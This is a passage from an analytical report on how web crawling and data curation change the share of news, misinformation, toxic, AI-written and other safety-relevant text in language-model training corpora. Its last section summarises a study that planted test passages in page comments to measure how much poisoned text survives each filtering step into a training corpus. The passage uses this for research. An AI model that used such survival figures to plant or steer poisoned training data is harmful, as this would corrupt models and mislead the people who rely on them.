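Ostendorff's proposed policy would probably recover some of the missing news and research. It would also have the crawler filter content that developers who use the archive can now judge for themselves. If three pages from a support forum for victims of harassment scored badly, the crawler would skip the rest of the forum, and no developer could later restore it from that crawl. Ostendorff warns that the policy could reduce the share of languages, regions and types of content that the classifiers score poorly, and suggests setting aside part of the budget for broader exploration.

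His simulations also don't show what such a crawler would discover, because they divide a budget among pages that Common Crawl had already fetched and leave out the new links each page would have supplied. A host with dull pages can still link to valuable ones elsewhere, and centrality may be more useful for finding new sites than for judging the text on them.

### Central sites have less AI-generated text

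Machine-generated text is the only kind of safety-relevant content for which researchers have measured the share at different levels of the link graph. Visokay and colleagues ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

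The researchers sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least central tier, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The difference remained when the researchers gave every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types. The two least central tiers held 70.5% of the pages and accounted for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021.

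Favouring central sites therefore lowers the share of AI text in a crawl, but only moderately. If half of the web's pages were in the most central tier and half in the least central, AI text would be on 19.6% of them. A crawler twice as likely to include a central page as a peripheral one would collect a set of pages with AI text on 16.9%, a distortion ratio of 0.86. Even a crawler that took only central pages would have a ratio of 0.59.

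The crawl could contain too little AI text relative to what people publish and still contain too much relative to what they read. Over the whole study period, the most central tier held 4.2% of the pages with enough text to analyse, but someone clicking links at random would have spent 30.2% of their time there. Real readers do not click at random, but if they also favour central sites, they see a smaller share of AI text than the crawl contains.

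Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 archive, much lower than the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages a month later. Both studies used the open detector Open Pangram.

Part of the gap comes from how the two studies counted AI text. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of all captures. They also adjusted for AI text missed by the detector, Open Pangram, which found about 72.5% of the AI-written English text in their tests. Pew Research Center made no such adjustment and mentions no minimum length. If 42% of its pages were also too short and the detector flagged none of them, the two adjustments would raise its estimate from 10% to about 24% (10% / 0.58 / 0.725).

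The detector's settings probably explain some of the rest. On pages from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a mistake, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in Visokay and colleagues' study but about 1% in Pew's. Visokay and colleagues corrected for these mistakes, but the overall level is still much less certain than their interval of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests.

The two studies agree better about where AI text is common:

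| Type of domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pew Research Center, 2026 samples |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

In both studies, AI text is about twice as common on .com sites as on .org sites, and rarest on university and government sites. A crawl with a larger share of university and government pages would therefore contain less AI text. Neither study examined the content of the AI text, so the effect on safety is unknown.

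### Languages with few links

Visokay and colleagues found that in August 2026, 35.9% of the pages with enough text were only in English, 25.0% were in English and at least one other language, 37.3% contained no English, and the rest were in an unknown language. English therefore appeared on about 61% of the pages, compared with 63% in January 2019. Nobody has an independent count of the web's pages by language, so these shares alone cannot show that crawls over-represent English.

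Ostendorff's results suggest that link rankings favour English hosts. DCLM's classifier gave non-English hosts much higher scores than English ones, with medians of 0.29 and 0.0005. Within each group, more central hosts tended to score slightly higher, but when he combined the groups, more central hosts scored lower. That reversal can happen only if the low-scoring English hosts are more central on average. At a 10% budget, crawling by centrality also reached fewer top-level domains, such as .com or .de, than crawling in random order (223 compared with 422).

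This is partly because harmonic centrality adds up contributions from all sites, and people mostly link to pages in languages they read. Suppose that 10 million sites are in one language and 50,000 in another, and that the leading health website in each language has links from a tenth of the sites in that language. Direct links add 1 million to the first website's score and 5,000 to the second's, though each is equally prominent among its own readers. Longer routes through international sites add to both scores and reduce the ratio between them, but the website in the larger language will still usually rank higher.

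Even a crawl that kept every language's exact share of the web would contain little safety-relevant text in small languages. Suppose a language makes up 0.1% of a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, and 0.2% of the pages in that language promote hate or violence, the share that Mendu and colleagues found in English. The crawl would contain about 4,300 such pages in that language, compared with about 1.75 million in English, the main language of about 41% of pages. Later filters may widen or narrow the gap.

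A model trained on this crawl might produce less abuse in the small language, but it would have few examples to help it recognise local slurs and coded insults. The crawl would also contain little public health advice and few corrections of local rumours in that language. However, a multilingual model may learn hazardous technical knowledge from English text and then express it in another language. Thin coverage of a language could therefore leave a model with much of the dangerous knowledge but little of the local text that would help it detect misuse.

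Detectors also tend to be weaker in these languages, which makes such gaps hard to measure. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the AI-written text in Visokay and colleagues' non-English tests, and more than half of the non-English pages in their sample were in languages missing from their validation data. Toxicity detectors may have similar weaknesses, so a low count of abusive pages in a small language could mean that the crawl contains few of them or that the detector misses most of them.

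## Which sites refuse crawlers, and what their absence does to the mixture

A site can rank near the top of the link graph yet contribute nothing to a crawl because its owner refuses crawlers. Well-known sites, which link rankings favour, are also the most likely to refuse. Newspapers refuse far more often than misinformation sites do, which removes much of the reliable reporting from the crawl. Among ordinary websites, refusal is too rare to explain much of what Common Crawl misses.

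### Four ways to refuse

The simplest way for a site to refuse crawlers is a robots.txt rule. Anyone can read a site's robots.txt, so most research on refusal counts these rules. The rules stop only crawlers whose operators choose to obey them, as Common Crawl does.

A server can also reject a crawler's requests, whether or not the crawler would have obeyed a rule. The site's owner may set this up or leave it to a network provider such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Researchers who send requests under the crawler's name can detect blocking by name, but not blocking by IP address.

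Paywalls keep out people as well as crawlers, although some of them don't stop CCBot.

Finally, an owner can write to Common Crawl and ask it to stop collecting a site or to delete what it already has. This is the only one of the four methods that targets text in older crawls. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a registry of all the legal requests it had received, partly to alert developers who use the archive.

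### News sites and misinformation sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. They took both lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for accuracy and political leaning, and checked each site's robots.txt for rules against 63 AI-related crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler. About a quarter of the misinformation sites had no such file, and when all working sites are counted, the figures are 58% and 7%.

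The researchers also used the Internet Archive's old copies of these files to track the rules over time. These are the shares of sites that shut out CCBot:

| Date | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 42.9% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 47.9% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |

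The biggest jump in blocking came within months of OpenAI announcing its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023. The share of reputable sites that blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, and reached nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

Popularity explains only part of the gap. Among the roughly 10,000 most visited sites, the two groups refused crawlers about equally often, but they diverged among less visited sites. Even among 14 very popular misinformation sites, ten had no rules against AI crawlers.

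Blocking by servers follows a different pattern from robots.txt rules. The researchers requested each site's homepage under an invented name and then under two names associated with Anthropic, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI. About a quarter of each group rejected ClaudeBot (24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites), while 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites rejected both names. Among the sites that rejected both, nearly half of the reputable ones also had robots.txt rules against both, but only one of the 56 misinformation sites did. Counts of robots.txt rules therefore miss nearly all of this blocking by misinformation sites. The researchers did not test the name CCBot, so the rates for Common Crawl may differ.

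#### Political leaning

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites blocked CCBot and 10.6% blocked GPTBot. Among the top thousand sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot, as did more than 14% of news and politics sites, 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shopping sites.

They then looked at 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets with high factual ratings, 55.4% refused GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ratings. Politically neutral outlets refused it most often (58.0%), followed by left-leaning outlets (19.6%) and right-leaning ones (4.1%).

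The difference between left and right disappeared when they classified sites by audience instead. For about 15,200 domains, they used an earlier study of whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to each one on Twitter. Among domains with a balanced audience, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. The results for CCBot were similar. In September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, its refusal rates had been almost equal, at 2.6% for balanced domains and 3.0% for partisan ones. The evidence that refusals reduce the share of sites with politically balanced audiences is therefore stronger than the evidence that they favour one side.

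### Which articles a scraper could fetch before the new rules

News was already slightly harder to scrape than misinformation before publishers began blocking AI crawlers. For *Quantifying the Systematic Bias in the Accessibility and Inaccessibility of Web Scraping*, Dahlke, Kumar and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,238 consenting American adults from August to December 2020. A year later, they used an automated Chrome browser to revisit 106,685 news and misinformation pages that the participants had opened.

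| Result | News | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Page loaded without restriction | 91.1% | 95.9% |
| Paywall, login or similar message | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Error from the server | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| No page at all | 0.1% | 0.9% |

If misinformation made up 10% of the original pages, it would make up 10.5% of those that loaded without restriction. A few large sites can dominate such figures. For example, more than three quarters of the requests to *The New York Times* returned an error, which may also help explain why conservative news loaded more often (96.3%) than liberal news (89.6%). Paywalls and similar messages became more common, reaching 2.9% of the news pages after two years.

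Paywalls seem to matter much less in the American study than in the German study of news articles, where they accounted for most of the large discrepancies that researchers inspected. The studies covered different countries and years, and the American one used a full browser, while the German scrapers, like CCBot, did not run scripts.

Misinformation sites pose a different problem because many of them disappear altogether. Dahlke and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that 575 of 758 disinformation sites (76%) were no longer available. A monthly crawler may well have captured them while they were online, but anyone scraping an old list of such sites today will miss most of them.

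### How much the mixture changes

Suppose that misinformation makes up 10% of news pages, and that 5% of misinformation sites and 45% of reputable sites shut out the crawler. The 10% is invented, while the refusal rates are rounded from the CCBot figures above. Let m be misinformation's share of news pages, and let b(m) and b(r) be the shares of misinformation and reputable pages that the crawler loses. Misinformation's share of the news in the crawl is then

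m′ = m(1 − b(m)) / [m(1 − b(m)) + (1 − m)(1 − b(r))].

With these figures, the misinformation the crawler collects makes up 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 of all news, and the reputable reporting it collects makes up 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.495. Misinformation's share rises from 10% to 0.095 / 0.59, or about 16%, a distortion ratio of 1.6.

The refusals leave the crawl with much less reliable reporting but about the same amount of misinformation. If news makes up 5% of the pages the crawler could collect, misinformation starts at 0.5% of the total and reputable reporting at 4.5%. After the refusals, misinformation makes up 0.48% of the remaining pages and reputable reporting 2.5%.

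Including server blocking changes the result little. If it removes another 9 or 10 percentage points from each group, as the figures for sites that rejected both Anthropic names suggest, misinformation's share of the news is about 17%. If servers instead treat CCBot as they treat ClaudeBot, and half of the reputable sites that block it already have a robots.txt rule, the share is about 15%.

#### Sites are not pages

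The calculation assumes that sites that refuse crawlers have as many pages as sites that don't, but large sites probably refuse more often. In a 2024 audit, Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three training corpora, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains (summarised in Lawenda, *Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026).

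If the reputable sites that refuse crawlers hold 60% of reputable pages rather than 45%, misinformation's share rises to 21%. But large misinformation sites may also refuse more often than small ones. If 30% of misinformation pages are also off limits, the share falls back to 16%. Common Crawl also limits the number of pages it takes from each host, so a crawl would have included only part of a very large newspaper site even if the site had allowed it.

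#### Older crawls remain

A new robots.txt rule does not remove pages from earlier crawls. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, and found that more than 20% of its text collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains had blocked Common Crawl from crawling by August 2025.

If a developer combines equal amounts of news from crawls made before and after the refusals, misinformation makes up about 13% of the news rather than 16%. But the older half can't contain reports on later events. Publishers began refusing in large numbers less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, so older crawls have little press coverage of how widely used chatbots behave. Refusals are likely to remove a larger share of that coverage than of reporting on subjects that newspapers had covered for decades.

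#### Other routes into training data

Some text reaches developers even though the site refuses crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies that found the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed robots.txt, but other crawlers may not. Cloudflare accused the AI company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such rules. Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* argues that the accusation seemed to confuse training-data crawlers with something quite different.

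A page can also enter training data indirectly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a site blocks GPTBot but lets ChatGPT open pages for users, its text may appear in conversations that OpenAI could later train on. *The New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave Software of selling scraped news to AI developers for training, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. Some developers license news directly, and outlets such as *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others.

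If a developer recovered half of the refused pages of each type by other routes, misinformation would make up about 12% of the news in its training data, though the refused pages would still be missing from Common Crawl.

#### What happened to FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb and found that the share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. That drop of roughly two fifths is close to what the calculation predicts for reputable reporting, but the match could be a coincidence, because paywalls, the crawler's priorities and growth in other kinds of text could all have contributed. The researchers do not claim that sites' refusal of crawlers caused the drop.

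The share from domains with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, a relative increase of 12%. In their discussion, the researchers report much larger increases when comparing the periods before and after 2023, 54.6% for left-wing domains and 43.5% for right-wing ones. Both sets of figures show an increase, but its size is very uncertain.

They also looked for a decline in educational quality but found none. The share of FineWeb's text that scored well enough to qualify for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. A quality score can therefore improve while a corpus loses reliable news, so developers who monitor only the score could miss the loss.

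### The dispute over paywalls and deletion

On 4 November 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, he reported that Common Crawl's archive held millions of paywalled articles and that AI developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had used it. He also reported that articles from *The New York Times* and Danish publishers were still available after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them, and wrote that the organisation appeared to be lying to publishers.

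Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, called the accusation false and denied that the crawler goes behind paywalls. He said staff cannot edit published archive files to delete pages without breaking the files' integrity. Instead, they exclude the pages' addresses from later crawls and make them inaccessible through Common Crawl's public search tools and indexes. He also said an empty search result was never meant as legal confirmation that a page had been deleted.

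Both sides' accounts imply that old articles can remain in the archive's files after a removal request. The two sides disagree about whether Common Crawl was honest with publishers about this, and whether collecting an article that a script would have hidden counts as going behind a paywall. A developer who downloads a whole crawl from 2019 for training data can therefore still get articles that no longer appear in a search of the index.

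Publishers have since increased the pressure on Common Crawl. In April 2026, a group of 20 that includes CNN, NBC and USA Today asked it to remove content from dozens of their websites, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In June, the trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, described in Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026). The trade body argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so Common Crawl should need permission before collecting anything. It also alleges that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying with publishers' instructions and only later cited technical obstacles and their cost.

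Common Crawl told a British government consultation that opt-outs from AI training should bind whoever trains on the data, not organisations that build archives. Researchers could then still study pages from sites that opt out, but each AI developer would have to filter those pages out. If every developer complied, the effect on a training corpus would be the same as if the archives had left the pages out.

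By June 2026, Common Crawl's registry included the BBC, *The Guardian* and Reuters, along with more than 900 news sites in a single entry from another trade association, the News/Media Alliance. If Common Crawl excluded all of these sites from future crawls, the lost material would be mostly professional news. A successful demand to delete old material would have a larger effect, because older reporting currently partly offsets new refusals.

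The Internet Archive, another possible source of the missing articles, is also losing access. Techdirt's *Internet archive stories* cites a Nieman Lab analysis that found more than 340 American local news sites limit what the Archive can collect.

### Ordinary websites and the settings they inherit

News sites are not typical of the rest of the web. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3,445,751 working sites from Common Crawl's lists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains. The share of sites opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany's .de zone to 3.82% in the Czech .cz zone. Sites on a popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites, depending on the country.

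Lawenda also compared the files with templates from website platforms and hosting companies to find out who had written each opt-out. Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. On 23 of 25 sampled shops, the opt-out line was missing from the August 2026 capture but present in the September one, which suggests that Shoptet added it to all of them in one update.

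Site owners rarely change a vendor's default opt-out settings. Opt-outs that were on by default appeared on 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites, while those that owners had to switch on appeared on at most 2.1%. A high opt-out rate may therefore reflect the vendor's decision more than the wishes of the people who wrote the pages.

An opt-out also doesn't necessarily keep a site out of a crawl. Shoptet's line permits search and forbids AI training but not crawling, and the shops that carry it still appear regularly in Common Crawl. The line affects a model only if the developer reads it and removes the pages. Even then, most of the lost text would come from online shops, which probably publish little that is relevant to model safety.

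#### Opt-outs that Common Crawl's lists miss

Lists of sites taken from Common Crawl understate how often sites refuse crawlers, because a site that has always blocked CCBot rarely appears in them. To measure the error, Lawenda randomly sampled 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry's complete list, and 7,787 of the sampled domains responded.

| Slovak sites that responded | On Common Crawl's list | Not on the list |
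|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 2,010 | 5,777 |
| Any opt-out from AI training | 2.94% | 4.78% |
| Opt-out that names CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% |
| Opt-out that does not name CCBot | 2.59% | 2.03% |

Across the whole sample, 4.30% of sites opted out. A researcher who used only Common Crawl's list would find 2.94% and miss about a third of the opt-outs. The last row shows no clear difference between the two groups, so the gap comes from sites that name CCBot.

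In the same table, about three quarters of the working sites were absent from Common Crawl's list, but only 2.75% of those named CCBot in an opt-out. Even if server blocking, which the survey could not detect, were several times as common as these opt-outs, most of the missing sites would be missing for other reasons, such as having few links. Coverage bias on the ordinary web therefore depends mainly on which sites the crawler discovers and prioritizes, though refusal is a major cause among newspapers.

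#### Cloudflare's defaults

The network provider Cloudflare could make refusal much more common. It serves about 20% of the web, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). Until July 2025, its customers' sites admitted AI crawlers by default. Cloudflare (2025) then announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission, and it began asking the owners of new domains whether to allow them.

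In July 2026 Cloudflare announced narrower categories. Under the defaults in its *Your site, your rules* (2026), new domains from 15 September would block training crawlers only on pages with advertisements and would still admit search crawlers. A crawler that does both jobs would count as a training crawler, according to Cloudflare's documentation (2026). eWeek's *Deadline Set* reports that the change also covers existing free-plan customers who have never adjusted their settings.

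The effect on Common Crawl depends on whether Cloudflare treats CCBot as a training crawler. It probably does, since the robots.txt file it offers customers already disallows CCBot. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, 46 of the 47 sites with that file were absent from Common Crawl's list.

Such a default could narrow the gap between how often reputable sites and misinformation sites refuse crawlers. Many misinformation sites carry advertising, and those on Cloudflare's free plan would start refusing crawlers even if their owners did nothing. Pages without advertisements, including most government and university pages, many personal blogs and some forums, would stay open. A crawl could therefore lose more commercial text of all kinds than non-commercial text.

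### Writing about AI

The surveys above do not report separately on the main AI safety organisations and discussion forums, so it is unknown whether these sites block CCBot. Reading each site's robots.txt and looking up its pages in Common Crawl's index would be an easy way to find out. The index would also show which sites disappeared from recent crawls without any rule against CCBot.

The rates for other sites suggest that newspaper articles about AI are harder for a crawler to collect than essays on independent sites. Suppose that half of all pages about AI are newspaper articles and half are blog and forum posts, and that refusal removes 45% of the first group and 5% of the second. Newspaper articles would make up 37% of the AI pages in the crawl. Link rankings have the opposite effect because newspapers are usually more central than blogs, so the net result could favour either group.

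A platform's policy on AI crawlers can override an author's wishes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that Medium, an essay platform, announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers. If the blogger had published the essay about the chatbot's dangerous advice there, that policy could have kept it from them. On a self-hosted blog, the same essay would probably stay open to crawlers unless the blogger, a plugin or a network provider had added a rule to block them.

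Evidence is also thin for the other kinds of safety-relevant text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found less adult content in a 2025 crawl than among the most visited websites, but age checks and low link rankings could explain this as well as refusal. Extremist forums may welcome crawlers because they want an audience, or block them to avoid scrutiny, and the surveys of news and misinformation sites can't show which is more common.

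## What happens to the crawl before training

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects before training. Some filtering steps also remove the skew in the raw crawl, but the skew mostly survives. The biases described so far can therefore still affect the training corpus.

### How little of the crawl survives

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for each stage of curation. The developers started with 104 Common Crawl archives that run to the end of 2024.

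| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on addresses, length, spam and language | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of duplicates | 9.7 billion |
| In the training mix | 3.15 billion |

Only about 1.2% of the documents reached the training mix. But a low survival rate doesn't tell us what happened to the proportions.

To see why, take two types of page, a and b. Let p be a type's share of the web, π the chance that the crawl includes one of its pages, and k the chance that curation keeps a page once the crawl has it. For every page of type b, the corpus then contains this many pages of type a:

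[p(a) / p(b)] × [π(a) / π(b)] × [k(a) / k(b)].

The middle factor is the skew from the crawl, and the last is the skew from curation. If developers discard 99% of each type of page, the last factor is 1, and the crawl's skew passes into the corpus unchanged.

Curation cancels the skew only if k(a)/k(b) equals π(b)/π(a), which means the filters have to favour under-collected content by the same factor that the crawl under-collects it. If π(a) is zero, the whole product is zero, whatever the filters do.

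The objection therefore succeeds only where curation happens to select against what the crawl over-represents. Curation doesn't seem to select against hosts that the crawler covers more thoroughly. Ostendorff compared that coverage with the scores from his ten classifiers and found no correlation stronger than 0.07, positive or negative. For particular kinds of text, whether curation offsets the crawl's bias depends on the curation step.

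### Extracting the text

Developers first convert each page's HTML into plain text with a program called an extractor, and their choice of extractor strongly affects which pages survive filtering. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three common extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one. The essay about the chatbot's dangerous advice could therefore end up in one developer's corpus but not another's for reasons unrelated to its content.

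The choice of extractor can also affect whole sites. On 26.7% of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor accounted for at least 60% of those pages. Combining all three extractors increased the amount of text by up to 71%, or 58% after another round of duplicate removal. Some text that seems to be missing from the crawl is therefore already in it, and a different extractor would recover it.

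Extractors also differ in which parts of a page they keep. jusText looks for full sentences and generally drops tables, while Trafilatura tries to keep lists, tables and comments. Li and colleagues trained models on a mixture that included many pages with tables. A model scored 11.9 on questions about tables when a third extractor, Resiliparse, had processed those pages, and 1.6 when jusText had. Extraction could also remove a table of drug interactions or the quantities in a hazardous laboratory protocol, but nobody seems to have measured such losses for safety-relevant text.

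### Language filters

The Olmo developers kept only documents that a classifier identified as English. For a corpus like theirs, the objection is right about other languages. For example, it doesn't matter if the crawler found little Turkish text, because the filter discards Turkish anyway.

Developers of multilingual models do inherit the crawl's shortages, and a quality classifier can make them better or worse. DCLM's classifier, as described earlier, gave non-English hosts much higher scores than English ones. But Ostendorff found that a classifier from Nemotron-CC, a corpus that the chip maker NVIDIA built from Common Crawl, favoured English hosts, with a median score of 0.49 compared with 0.37 for the others. If developers applied these classifiers to all languages at once, DCLM's would counteract the crawl's apparent tilt towards English, while Nemotron-CC's would add to it.

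### Quality filters

Developers usually score the remaining pages with a classifier trained to recognise useful text. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts a sample of Common Crawl text into 24 topics and 24 formats to show what such classifiers select. The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both raised the shares of politics, health, science and history, and of academic writing and question-and-answer forums. DCLM's classifier kept more comment sections and creative writing than FineWeb-Edu's did.

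Both classifiers should therefore raise the share of reliable medical and scientific writing, along with any hazardous biology mixed in. Novels about rogue AIs and arguments between readers are more likely to pass DCLM's classifier than the other.

The two classifiers also select different sites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) reports that, on one 2021 crawl, the two shared only 368 of their top 1,000 domains. Filtering therefore has no single effect that could reliably offset the biases of crawling.

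A document's score depends on its style as well as its subject. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia raised their average score on FineWeb-Edu's classifier from 1.19 to 1.49. Developers commonly set the threshold at 3 or 4, so most documents would fail either way, but a rewrite could raise a borderline document enough to pass. A customer's own account of being misled by a chatbot may therefore score lower than an encyclopedic summary of the same events.

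A lot of writing about AI gets through these filters. Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 9.30% of the text in already filtered data, and 7.88% of the data for a later training stage, which included higher-quality text. Without counts for raw Common Crawl, we can't tell whether filtering raises or lowers the share of text about AI or about hazardous biology.

### Toxic text after filtering

Toxic text is the one kind of safety-relevant content that researchers have measured with the same method before and after curation. Mendu and colleagues found that 4.1% of pages in raw Common Crawl were toxic, compared with 2.11% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb. The totals hide large differences between categories:

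| Toxic pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm, including misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from removing sexual pages. If we subtract them from the totals, pages that are toxic only in other ways make up 1.9% of Common Crawl, 1.6% of C4 and 3.0% of FineWeb. FineWeb has a larger share of non-sexual toxic pages than the raw crawl.

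One likely reason is that the filters also remove many shopping pages. Mendu and colleagues found relatively more news, health, law and social topics in both filtered corpora, and a corpus with more discussion of society may also have more that is hateful or false. Detector errors could also explain part of the rise, since FineWeb has about three times as many topical pages, which are easy to mistake for toxic ones.

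Stranisci and Hardmeier found a similar pattern in sentences that mention named people. They trained a quality classifier on web pages that Reddit users had recommended. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those flagged by harm filters, which gives flagged sentences a distortion ratio of 1.26. A classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones, a ratio of 1.06. Quality filtering thus slightly raised the share of text that harm filters would remove.

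The effect of a blocklist depends on which words it contains. The list used to build C4 most often matched sexual words. A second list, drawn from a database of hate speech, most often matched terms such as "slave" and "married to", so it would also remove history and biography.

Crawling and curation probably both reduce the share of sexual content, since short-lived posts and age checks keep some of it out of the crawl and filters then lower its share further. The two stages may have opposite effects on hate speech. Deletion on Twitter gave hateful tweets a distortion ratio of 0.97, while the table suggests a ratio of about 1.5 for hateful pages during curation. But the table's figures are rounded so coarsely that the true curation ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.3, even before allowing for detector errors.

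### Removing duplicates

Monthly crawls repeatedly collect pages that stay online for a long time, which gives those pages extra weight in the data. Removing duplicates cancels this bias. The Olmo developers found that 67% of their filtered documents were exact copies of others, partly because the same sites were crawled repeatedly.

Lasting pages keep the rest of their advantage over short-lived posts, because it comes from posts that the crawler never captured.

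The developers then kept only the most recently crawled document from each group of near-identical ones. If a news site corrected a false sentence between crawls, the corrected article would probably replace the original in the corpus. The developers also removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy of each. If an archive quotes a long hateful post from a forum, this step could remove the quotation from the archive or the original from the forum.

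The Olmo developers later reintroduced some repetition by repeating pages with high quality scores up to seven times, and they discarded pages with low scores. *Olmo 3* gives an example in which the bottom 40% of pages are discarded and the top 5% appear seven times each. This amplifies the quality classifier's choices, but it adds no information from pages missing from the crawl.

### Following reader comments into a corpus

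Comments beneath articles are among the few kinds of text that researchers have followed through the whole process. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. They replaced comments in stored copies of the pages with short test passages, then applied the text extractor and filters used for Olmo 3.

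| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on addresses, length and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together keep 5.5% of the comments that survive extraction, so the full calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference.

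About 4% of comments in the crawl (0.719 × 0.055) reach the corpus, but the rate for pages in general is only slightly higher, so this is not strong support for the objection. In the Olmo 3 counts, 15.3% of documents passed the rules and the language filter, and 32.6% of those left after duplicate removal entered the training mix. Multiplying the two gives 5.0%, not counting the effect of duplicate removal. On these figures, comments have a distortion ratio of about 0.8.

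The original comments passed the filters more often than the test passages, at a rate of 7.2%. If they survived extraction at the same rate, their distortion ratio would be about 1.0. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different crawls, and removing duplicates changes which pages reach the quality filter. Still, it suggests that curation discards about 95% of comments while leaving their share of the text nearly unchanged. If the crawl has too few comments, for example because it misses those that load through scripts, that shortage would then carry over to the corpus.

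Graf and colleagues examined only one open pipeline and note that others may give different results. Their 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, not of the corpus. About 5% of all pages pass comparable filters, so comments would appear on roughly 2.7% of the documents that remain.

### Setting the mixture by topic

The objection is strongest where developers set the proportions of topics themselves. Olmo 3's developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and trained many small models on different mixtures. They used the results to predict which mixture would score best on their benchmarks, then adopted it. The chosen mixture contained much more science, mathematics, technology and software development than the crawl did.

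If developers decide that politics will supply 5% of the training text, it hardly matters whether politics made up 3% or 8% of the crawl. Quotas like this correct the skew between topics unless the crawl has too little text on one of them. The Olmo developers avoided repeating any topic more than about four to seven times, so a scarce topic could still fall short of its quota.

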